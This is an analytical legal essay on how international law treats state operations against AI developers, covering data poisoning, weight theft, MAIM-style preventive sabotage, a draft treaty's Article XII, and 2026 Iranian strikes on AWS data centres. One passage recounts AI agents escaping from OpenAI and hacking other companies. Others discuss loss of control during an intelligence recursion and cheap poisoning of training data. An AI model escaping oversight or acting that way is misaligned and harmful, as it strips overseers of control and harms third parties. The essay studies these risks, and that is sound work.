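The two-part test for intervention comes from the *Nicaragua* judgment and requires coercion in a matter that a state may decide freely. The International Court of Justice called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it. Force is an obvious case, but the court also held that the United States had intervened in Nicaragua merely by funding rebels there.

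Governments have since offered narrower and wider definitions of coercion. The Dutch position, reproduced by UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal, requires an attempt to make a state act, or refrain from acting, in a way it would not otherwise choose, with the goal of changing that state's behaviour. Braverman said more broadly that a state can be coerced if it loses control over a matter it may decide freely, even if no one can identify a specific act it was forced to take or prevented from taking. The German government compares the scale and effects of a cyber measure with those of coercion by other means.

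The difference between the two definitions matters for secret sabotage. A state that covertly poisons data makes no demand, and the victim cannot give in to pressure it does not know about. Such sabotage fits the Dutch definition badly, but under Braverman's the victim may still have lost control.

Attacking a company usually does not count as prohibited intervention under either definition. Chatham House, a London research institute, concluded that a state agent who hacks a private firm for ransom would not be committing prohibited intervention, even if the hack was coercive, because the firm's affairs are not the state's. It cited the 2014 attack on the Sands Casino in the United States, which investigators suspected Iran of carrying out. The attackers wiped hard drives, permanently erasing a vast amount of data, but the American government treated the attack as a crime and did not describe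 it as a breach of international law.

There are two ways in which a company's injury could still become coercion of its state. The attacker may use the company as a lever. Chatham House thinks the attack on Sony Pictures was arguably an intervention if North Korea wanted to pressure the United States into stopping the company's criticism of its leader. Or the state may depend on the company to perform a public function. Shutting a dominant social media platform for three days would not normally be intervention, but it could be if many people had no other way to submit welfare claims. Applied to the four test operations, the two rules give roughly these results:

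| Operation | Use of force | Prohibited intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | No | No, because State A takes something without pressing State B to decide anything |
| Flooding the public service | No on the American and British tests | Only if State A attaches a demand to State B, or the outage disables a public function |
| Poisoning the training data | Unlikely, unless State A can foresee that the faulty model will cause injury or destruction | Doubtful on the Dutch definition; arguable on the British one if State A wants to defeat State B's AI policy |
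| Damaging the cluster | Probably, if the damage is significant | Probably, if State A wants to change or defeat a policy of State B |

A state can strengthen its case by treating AI companies as strategic, as Britain has done by calling AI computing infrastructure "critical strategic assets". Chatham House considers critical infrastructure a matter for the state even when a private company owns it, and notes that governments increasingly link economic security with national security. Calling a company strategic therefore helps with the first part of the test, but it does not make an operation coercive. State A can copy the weights of the most strategically important company in State B and still leave every decision to State B's government. The label also cannot satisfy the first part of the test by itself, because governments could then extend the non-intervention rule to any company by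 adding it to a list.

Evidence that a state actually depends on the targeted work is more persuasive. In its statement in the UN compendium, the United States accepts that coercive interference with vaccine research could be unlawful intervention, because it affects a state's ability to protect its population's health. If State B had built its air defences around a model still in training, it could make a comparable argument about sabotage of that model.

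The purpose of strategic sabotage also poses a problem for Corn and Jensen. A government would probably poison another country's training data to stop that country from becoming a leading AI power. If a state is free to pursue AI leadership, an operation meant to prevent it looks a lot like an attempt to deprive the state of a protected prerogative. The saboteur could reply that it only made some data worse and left the government free to try again. This is plausible for a minor delay, but less so for a sustained campaign against a whole industry. Chatham House made a similar distinction in finance, where it saw a case for classifying Iran's 2011–13 traffic floods against the American financial sector as intervention. The floods lasted a cumulative 176 days and cost tens of millions of dollars.

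Britain's position is therefore less permissive than it first appears. It rejects a sovereignty rule but defines coercion broadly, so an operation that it does not consider a breach of sovereignty could still be unlawful intervention. Ney advised Pentagon lawyers to "tread carefully" on non-intervention, even where only a few states had publicly called an activity unlawful. The Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* argues that the coercion standard is becoming outdated because states can do serious harm without meeting it. That is a good reason to change the law, but it also means that the current ban on intervention does not cover some harmful operations.

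### When the developer works for the state

Corn and Jensen accept that whether data is private or public may matter in deciding if an operation touches a state's reserved affairs. That distinction is hard to draw for many AI projects. Kurosaki cites a count, as of January 2026, of nearly 130 national initiatives across more than 50 countries to build AI capabilities free of foreign control. A company in such a programme might be privately owned but train its model on government data, in a subsidised data centre, mainly for the army.

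If the non-intervention rule protected companies because of state involvement, governments that direct their AI industries closely would get more protection than those that leave them to the market. An American operation against a Chinese state laboratory could be unlawful while the same operation by China against Anthropic was not. Chatham House avoids this result by holding that companies' activities are not inherently governmental, even in states that control almost all of the economy. But this position goes too far if it means ignoring what a particular project is for. It seems better to look at the function the operation disrupts than at who owns the company. A state laboratory that makes a commercial chatbot would then get no special protection, while a private company running a tax system might.

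### The cost to a state's own companies

Any state can use these arguments. China could rely on Corn and Jensen's reasoning to poison an American developer's data, and it would not need a large budget. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60.

The trade-off Kurosaki describes therefore leaves British and American AI developers exposed. His example is a trial in April 2023 that connected American, British and Australian drones and retrained their AI models in flight. If an adversary stole or corrupted the training data, Britain would have no clear basis to call the intrusion a violation of sovereignty, and so could not respond with countermeasures on that ground. It would be left with retorsion or the plea of necessity.

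Braverman anticipated part of this and stressed that retorsion is always available to Britain and its allies. A defender of latitude could go further and argue that, if no rule forbids non-destructive intrusion, Britain is as free to intrude as the thief. It could then break into the thief's network and look for the stolen files without relying on the law of countermeasures.

A victim state with a strong cyber force can use that freedom, but one with a promising AI company and no such force is only exposed to other states' use of it. Even Britain may use it too late, because nobody can recall model weights once copies have spread. These are strong reasons for a government to want a different rule, but they do not show that the rule exists, and the British argument is about what states have already accepted.

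### Promises about commercial espionage

The United States has tried to distinguish spying for national security, which it considers normal, from stealing business secrets to help its own companies. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets intended to give its companies a competitive advantage. This was a political commitment, not a treaty. The G20 made a similar declaration two months later.

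At first the commitment seemed to have some effect. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, before the two leaders met. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the commitment. That December, prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, who they said worked with the Ministry of State Security, over a long campaign against technology companies and their customers. Britain said the campaign went against China's commitments to Britain and the G20. China denied the accusations.

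The two governments' complaints tend to support Ney's view of the law. The governments relied on criminal charges and accusations of broken promises rather than on a customary ban on economic espionage. The need for a special promise also suggests they did not think such a ban existed. Repeated promises and protests could eventually help create one, but only if states came to treat the commitment as a legal duty and mostly kept it.

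AI makes the commitment harder to apply, because the same model can serve an army and a company. Whether a state has broken the commitment depends on why it stole, and outsiders rarely have good evidence of that. If State A's intelligence service copies a model's weights for military use and gives them to a domestic developer a year later, the developer gets the advantage the commitment was meant to deny it, and State A can still claim to have complied.

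## The case for preventive sabotage of dangerous AI projects

Corn and Jensen defended only sabotage that stays below the threshold of force. Other writers start from the danger of projects that aim at superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that if a rival's project threatened a state's survival, that state could justifiably disable the project before it succeeded, or would do so regardless of the law.

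### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this case appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because it could not escape retaliation.

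Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the premises in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on its promises to behave well. A state could also gain this lead quickly through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Humans would be especially likely to lose control of AI at that stage, so even allies would have reason for alarm. Sabotage is feasible because the most advanced projects depend on huge data centres that are hard to put underground, on fragile chip supplies and on companies with lax security.

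The proposed responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that Hendrycks and his co-authors present physical attack as a last resort.

To make the stand-off more stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to explain which projects they would act against, discuss those limits with rivals, and let each other verify what their data centres are doing. They also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a breakout. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this would require security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt each other's work. That is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, about where OpenAI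 and Anthropic already are, though the scale measures only protection against theft. A rival that can get in to check on a project can probably also steal the model.

### Prediction, recommendation and legal claim

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will sabotage threatening projects and partly a recommendation that they prepare to do so. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, criticizes the original paper for blurring the two, and a defender of that paper conceded in the comments that it could have been clearer.

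Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later assigned probabilities to the prediction in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, taking the case where the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, which is surely the more dangerous outcome.

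TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents MAIM to general readers, calls on the United States to make clear that any destabilising rival project "will provoke retaliation". Whether that is wise depends on judgements that no forecast can settle. The judgements Delaney lists are how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe, and how much worse or better a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated.

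Hendrycks and Khoja also come close to a legal claim. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. But they cite no rule of the UN Charter, and they accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes. They may be right, but they are conceding that the norm they need does not exist yet.

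### Whether the threat would work

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI development advances gradually, so Wildeford and Delaney worry that a leading state could keep taking steps too small to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research, is a usable red line, and that deterrence can survive some vagueness. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to prompt a nuclear response, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would recognise a national blackout, whereas AI systems could take over research without any obvious day on which humans stopped doing it. David Abecassis, a critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja think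 months or years more likely.

Even a clear red line is of little use if rivals cannot see a state crossing it. Developers could hide training or spread it across many sites, and outsiders may misjudge a model's abilities even when they know it exists. Barnett and Scher say that states must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project before it is completed. They suggest increasing visibility, as the Treaty on Open Skies did by allowing reconnaissance flights, or slowing any breakout by dismantling data centres and chip factories.

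Rehman and colleagues fear that a state would attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any race to superintelligence carries that risk, with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM created the problem, but it is less reassuring to a government deciding whether to adopt a policy of attacking on uncertain evidence.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long. The victim can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere, and Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage would remain possible as each side fixed the vulnerabilities used in the last operation. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

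Rehman and colleagues also object that the threat gives a determined government little reason to halt its programme, because it loses the programme whether it halts it or another state destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a rival completely, since it can make the riskiest methods less attractive and force the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. On this account, MAIM could slow and redirect a race that it cannot prevent. That is more plausible than the original claim, but it is also a smaller benefit to weigh against the risk of war.

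Sabotage carries a considerable risk of escalation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could well decide that sabotage was more dangerous than American superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once that war had begun. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that escalating gradually would leave time to negotiate, but Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

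There is also disagreement about whether superintelligence would bring domination. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that American nuclear weapons are spread between missiles, bombers and submarines, and that physics limits the range at which sound can reveal a submarine. It leaves open whether AI could attack the systems that transmit launch orders. A state that keeps a working nuclear deterrent will also find it harder to claim in law that a rival's training run threatens its survival.

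### Article XII

A draft treaty offers a more formal version of preventive sabotage. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They mainly fear that superintelligence would escape human control and kill everyone, whoever built it. Article XII of the treaty therefore states that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten all parties. It invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

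*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement with a commentary. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors would check the chips. The ban would cover a new run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training used about four times the limit. The limit gives governments a measurable red line, which MAIM lacks, but better algorithms would make models trained below the limit more capable over time.

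Under Article XII, a party may take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, at the outset or as soon as security permits. Other parties agree not to retaliate against action that meets these conditions.

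The treaty's Executive Council would review each action afterwards. Its two initial members would be the United States and China, so each would help review any action it had taken itself.

### Self-defence and imminence

Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take this literally, but many accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces entered American territory and destroyed a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to an article in *JUSTICE*, Britain used similar language in an 1893 arbitration, referring to emergencies with "no time for diplomatic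 expostulation". A training run that lasts months usually leaves time for diplomatic protest.

Lawyers describe force used against an imminent attack as anticipatory. Preventive force is aimed at a danger that might become an attack later, and most states and lawyers consider it unlawful. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

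Disabling an AI project looks preventive, because a training run is not an attack and even a finished superintelligence would harm a rival only if someone used it or lost control of it. The best counterargument is that imminence depends on the opportunity to act rather than on time. Most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts thought that a state may act in its last feasible window if an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and waiting would leave the victim unable to defend itself. An intelligence recursion could close such a window. But a company that wants to sell a better model is not committed to an attack, nor is a government that merely wants to stay ahead. A state would have a much stronger case if it had intercepted a rival's plans to use the model to disarm it.

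Self-defence is an even worse fit for the main concern behind Article XII, which is that a developer could lose control of its system by accident. In that case, no state would have decided to attack anyone. The resulting catastrophe could be worse than a war, but Article 51 covers armed attacks, not dangerous negligence.

Some scholars would relax the imminence requirement. Grimal and Pollard (2023) defend pre-emptive force against some grave threats that are not imminent, a position they call "highly provocative". They argue that AI could help a state make better decisions about force, so their argument does not directly support attacking AI projects.

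Scher and colleagues rely on state practice instead. Their examples include Stuxnet, malware reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Governments do attack weapons programmes they fear, but this does not by itself make the attacks lawful. According to the Lieber Institute, many commentators think Stuxnet was a use of force, but no state has said so, and its makers never justified it as self-defence.

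More recent practice may be no better as precedent. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* accuses the American government of abandoning any pretence of legality in its 2026 operation. If the accusation is right, the operation does little to support a right of preventive self-defence, because the government did not claim a legal right to act, as the *Nicaragua* reasoning requires.

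The same problem affects the threats on which MAIM depends. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's data centre if a training run continued could therefore break the Charter even if it never attacked. Actions lower on the escalation ladder need no claim of self-defence if they fall short of force and break no other rule.

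### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity looks more promising than countermeasures because it does not depend on wrongdoing by the other state. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law largely fails to regulate the development of disruptive military technology, so a state that builds dangerous AI may well have broken no obligation, in which case its rivals could not use countermeasures.

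Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows a state to invoke necessity only if it faces a grave and imminent peril and has no other way to avert it. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and the state invoking necessity must not have contributed to the situation. A familiar example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off the English coast in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the leaking oil, and nobody protested.

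Imminence is more flexible under the plea of necessity than in self-defence. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. The court held that a mere possibility was not enough, and Hungary lost on this point.

Most estimates do not treat an AI catastrophe as certain. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that governments would never tolerate such a risk from anything else. This argument is persuasive as policy but harder to sustain as a plea of necessity, because the Court requires the peril to be more than a possibility. The International Law Commission accepted, however, that some scientific uncertainty need not defeat the plea if the available evidence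 clearly establishes the peril.

The evidence for preventive sabotage has become stronger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents escaped from OpenAI onto the internet and hacked other companies in the summer of 2026. This is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its systems for a time. To justify sabotage, however, a state would have to show that a particular training run will end in catastrophe, and the incident does not establish that.

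The other conditions are also hard to meet. State A must have no other way to protect itself, even an expensive one, and the developer's home state will say that its own essential interests are at stake. The rule on contribution is especially awkward for the United States and China. They have the most capable saboteurs, but their AI race makes the danger urgent, so each could accuse the other of helping to create the peril.

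Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, one from which states may not depart, and lawyers generally include at least the ban on aggressive force among these norms. The plea therefore has little practical use for the four test operations. Copying the weights does not stop the project and creates another copy of the dangerous model. Flooding the public service would not necessarily interrupt training. Poisoning the data might cause a delay, but planting hidden faults in a system that humans may not be able to control seems a reckless way to make anyone safer. Damaging the cluster would halt the work, at least for a while, but the plea is least likely to excuse this operation because it probably counts as force.

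### The Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council may impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, even if the danger is neither imminent nor unlawful. A Council decision would give preventive action a firmer legal basis than any argument about self-defence.

The United States and China can each veto a UN Security Council decision to authorise sabotage, as can Russia, Britain and France, so the Council cannot authorise action against the projects that MAIM is mainly about. It could still act against a developer in a state with no veto and no permanent member to protect it, as it did when it imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. The Council would be most likely to help if Washington and Beijing had already agreed to stop superintelligence, as the draft treaty assumes.

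### Consent by treaty

States could instead agree in advance to let others act on their territory. Valid consent makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful, within the limits of the consent. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent, even for the use of force, by giving the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether a government's advance consent to force can bind a later government that objects when the force is used. Consent to inspections, seizure of chips or remote shutdown is easier to defend legally.

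Article XII goes further by permitting action against "a Party or a non-Party". Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies the principle that a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent. If State B never joined, the parties' promise not to treat a strike as aggression would bind only them, and State B could still call it aggression and defend itself. The reference to Article 51 does not solve this problem, because the parties to one treaty cannot widen the Charter's exceptions at the expense of non-parties.

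A state that joined and then left is a harder case. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, and the state remains subject to protective actions afterwards. Treaties can provide for some obligations to survive withdrawal, so the state's earlier consent might still carry some legal weight. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those sanctions were binding because North Korea was still a UN member, and they did not authorise force, so they are better evidence for the Council's powers than for the treaty's.

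### American policy in 2026

No government appears to have publicly claimed a right to sabotage a foreign AI project because the project is dangerous. The closest thing in Washington is a proposal in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the think tank CNAS by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes. The report urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks.

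*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented Stokes's exercise as a call to consider bombing. Stokes does discuss sabotage, and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", but the exercise does not amount to a policy. He also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which weakens the usual reason for intervening.

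The United States also has no settled policy on attacks against its own AI developers. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, no American office is responsible for extending deterrence to AI-specific threats, and researchers still need to work out what legal authority the government has to respond to hostile acts against AI companies.

Stokes reports that the leaders of the two governments discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. If that channel is working, a government that sabotages the other side's developer without first raising its concerns through it will struggle to show that it had no other way to protect itself.

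## AI companies as targets in armed conflict

An operation that would be unlawful in peacetime can become lawful once the states involved are at war. The law of armed conflict then allows both sides to destroy military objectives and forbids them to attack civilians or civilian objects, regardless of who started the war. A strike can therefore comply with this law and still violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

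Until 1 March 2026, lawyers had little state practice to draw on regarding commercial computing in armed conflict. That day, Iran attacked data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud business whose customers include AI developers, banks and governments.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded partly by firing on neighbouring states. AWS said drones "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (Fortune, 2026). These were physical strikes with explosive drones, not cyber operations. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. AWS said a drone had landed nearby, while RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Iran may not have been aiming at the site.

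The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Cloud providers divide each region into separate zones so that customers can switch if one fails. According to Abuwasel's *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026), the strikes impaired two of the three UAE zones at once, along with one in Bahrain. Some customers had planned only for the loss of one zone. Banking, payment and food-delivery apps failed in the UAE. Most customers there later resumed work from other regions, but in September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or at one of the UAE sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

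The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility. Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports a firmer justification, that the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. It adds that American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

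American forces were using commercial AI in the war. The chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, confirmed that its systems there included Anthropic's model Claude, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026). *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that AI systems helped American forces find and rank roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

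No public evidence shows that any of this work was done in the Gulf data centres. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on military premises. But running a model close to the fighting saves time, so any military use of the Gulf sites more likely involved running AI than storing data.

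Iran went on to threaten technology companies by name. *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a list of about 30 sites from Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the IRGC. Tasnim chose most of them because they developed AI or coordinated cloud services, and listed only four offices for allegedly serving "military entities". On 31 March the IRGC named 18 companies as legitimate targets, including Nvidia, Palantir and the Emirati AI firm G42, but also JP Morgan and Tesla. It threatened to act against one of their facilities for every assassination in Iran (IntelliNews, *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*). In April an IRGC officer threatened to destroy OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate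 data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

### Whether serving an army makes a company a target

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must make an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in whole or in part, must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, but this definition binds them as customary law.

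The case for treating an AI company as a military objective starts from modern forces' heavy dependence on commercial computing. An army that analyses its intelligence on a rented cloud needs that cloud much as it once needed its own headquarters. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, an object's contribution to military action need not be direct. Buzatu points out that armed forces buy commercial AI because it is often better than anything they could build as quickly, so ignoring a system's military use whenever civilians share it would overlook real military strength.

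American doctrine also treats objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military targets. The United States relied on this reasoning when it bombed oil facilities that financed Islamic State. Few other states accept it, but an enemy of the United States could use it to justify attacking an AI company whose products or taxes supported the American war economy.

The opposing view is that Article 52 covers objects, not companies, so each building has to qualify separately, based on what it is doing or will do for the enemy's forces. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on whether a specific facility is actually serving military operations at that moment. Just Security adds that a contract between Amazon and a military is not enough. A company's advertising sales office is still civilian even if another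 division runs a military cloud.

This narrower view fits the treaty better, and much of Iran's case fails under it. Developing AI does not by itself contribute to military action, and the threat against Stargate depended on what the United States did to Iran's infrastructure, not on how anyone was using the campus. Some commercial sites could still be lawful targets. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data centre supporting the Pentagon's main cloud programme is targetable. Microsoft reserves whole cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon.

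Whether a site that trains models is a lawful target depends heavily on what it is doing when it is attacked. Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an Amazon data centre in Indiana. That past use does not make the site a lawful target, since destroying it would not take the finished model away from the army. Kalpouzos thinks the site could become one while it is training a model for current military operations, for example by fine-tuning how the model classifies objects. The case for attacking an ordinary training run is weaker, because the attacker would have to show that the enemy's forces intend to use the resulting model and that stopping the run would bring a definite advantage. Both are hard to show for a product months from release.

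An attacker must establish what a data centre is used for before striking it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, and on the prevailing view it must treat an object as civilian if doubt remains. If Iran really attacked the data centres to find out what they did, it struck before making the required verification. Verification is difficult, though, because cloud providers move work between sites and hide it from outsiders. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, even the provider may not know what a given building supports.

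In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) argue that the Iranian strikes were likely war crimes, because they found no public information that the sites had a military use. Buzatu and Just Security are more cautious and say that the public record is too thin to establish whether the strikes were lawful. That caution seems right for an accusation of war crimes, which depends on what Iranian commanders knew and intended. Otherwise it does not help Iran much, because the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not about to acquire one.

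### Proportionality and precautions at a shared data centre

Suppose State A and State B are at war, and a developer in State B rents part of a large data centre. One hall runs a model that selects targets for State B's army. The other halls hold a hospital network's patient records, a bank's payment system and the developer's public chatbot.

On the dominant view, the military hall makes the whole building a military objective, but State A may still not be allowed to bomb it. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". State A must judge this on what it can foresee before the attack. This test is separate from the proportionality required in self-defence or countermeasures, which also applies outside war.

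States disagree about which civilian harm an attacker must count when judging proportionality. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a building that an attacker cannot hit separately. On their approach, State A could disregard the hospital's and the bank's servers and weigh only harm to people and other property. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, would count the civilian servers as well. If an enemy military had been using the AWS sites in the Gulf in a way that made them military objectives, the American approach would have allowed Iran to leave every civilian server inside them out of its calculation.

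Both approaches count foreseeable harm outside the building. If patients will probably die because doctors cannot open their records, State A must weigh those deaths. It need not weigh inconvenience. Just Security treats the loss of access to bank accounts in Dubai as inconvenience, unless it led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a service can count when nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Moffet and Travers stress that the effects can spread far, because water, electricity and transport may all depend on the same machines.

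The military advantage depends partly on backups. If the army can move its model to another site within minutes, State A gains little from destroying this one. State A could prevent the move by hitting several sites at once, but that would also cut off the civilian customers' backups, as in the UAE.

State A must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. If it can limit a strike to the military hall, or use a cyber operation to cut the army off from the model while everything else keeps running, it should do that instead. Moffet and Travers cite a rule in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* against attacking a mostly civilian data centre as a single target when a more focused cyber operation could reach the military servers. This favours cyber operations over bombs, but only if the state has the necessary access or time to get it.

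State B must also take feasible steps to protect its civilians from attack, which could include moving the army's model elsewhere. South Korea, for example, has a separate defence data centre, and Amazon offers the Pentagon self-contained modules. If State B cannot separate the systems, it could at least keep military models out of buildings that hold medical or banking data. Hickey and colleagues note that providers often separate military and civilian data through software while keeping both on the same hardware, which protects the data from other customers but not from a drone strike.

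Moffet and Travers compare mixing military and civilian computing to putting a munitions factory in a residential area, and argue that states must physically separate the two. Their argument is strongest for a new data centre, where a government can plan for separation. It is weaker for an army already at war that cannot get enough advanced chips elsewhere, because the duty extends only to what is feasible. State B's failure to separate military from civilian computing would not release State A from its duties to the hospital's patients.

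### How the rules apply to cyber operations

The rules on targeting, proportionality and precautions mainly govern "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. A drone strike qualifies, and so does a cyber operation that makes chips overheat and fail, because it causes physical damage.

States and experts disagree about whether disabling a system without breaking it is an attack. Most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts would call such an operation an attack if the victim had to replace physical parts, and some of this majority would set a lower threshold. The ICRC counts any operation designed to disable a computer or network. France counts a temporary loss of service if the victim must act to restore it, whereas Israel requires expected injury or physical damage. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) finds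 some convergence among states that have published their views, but says that gaps remain.

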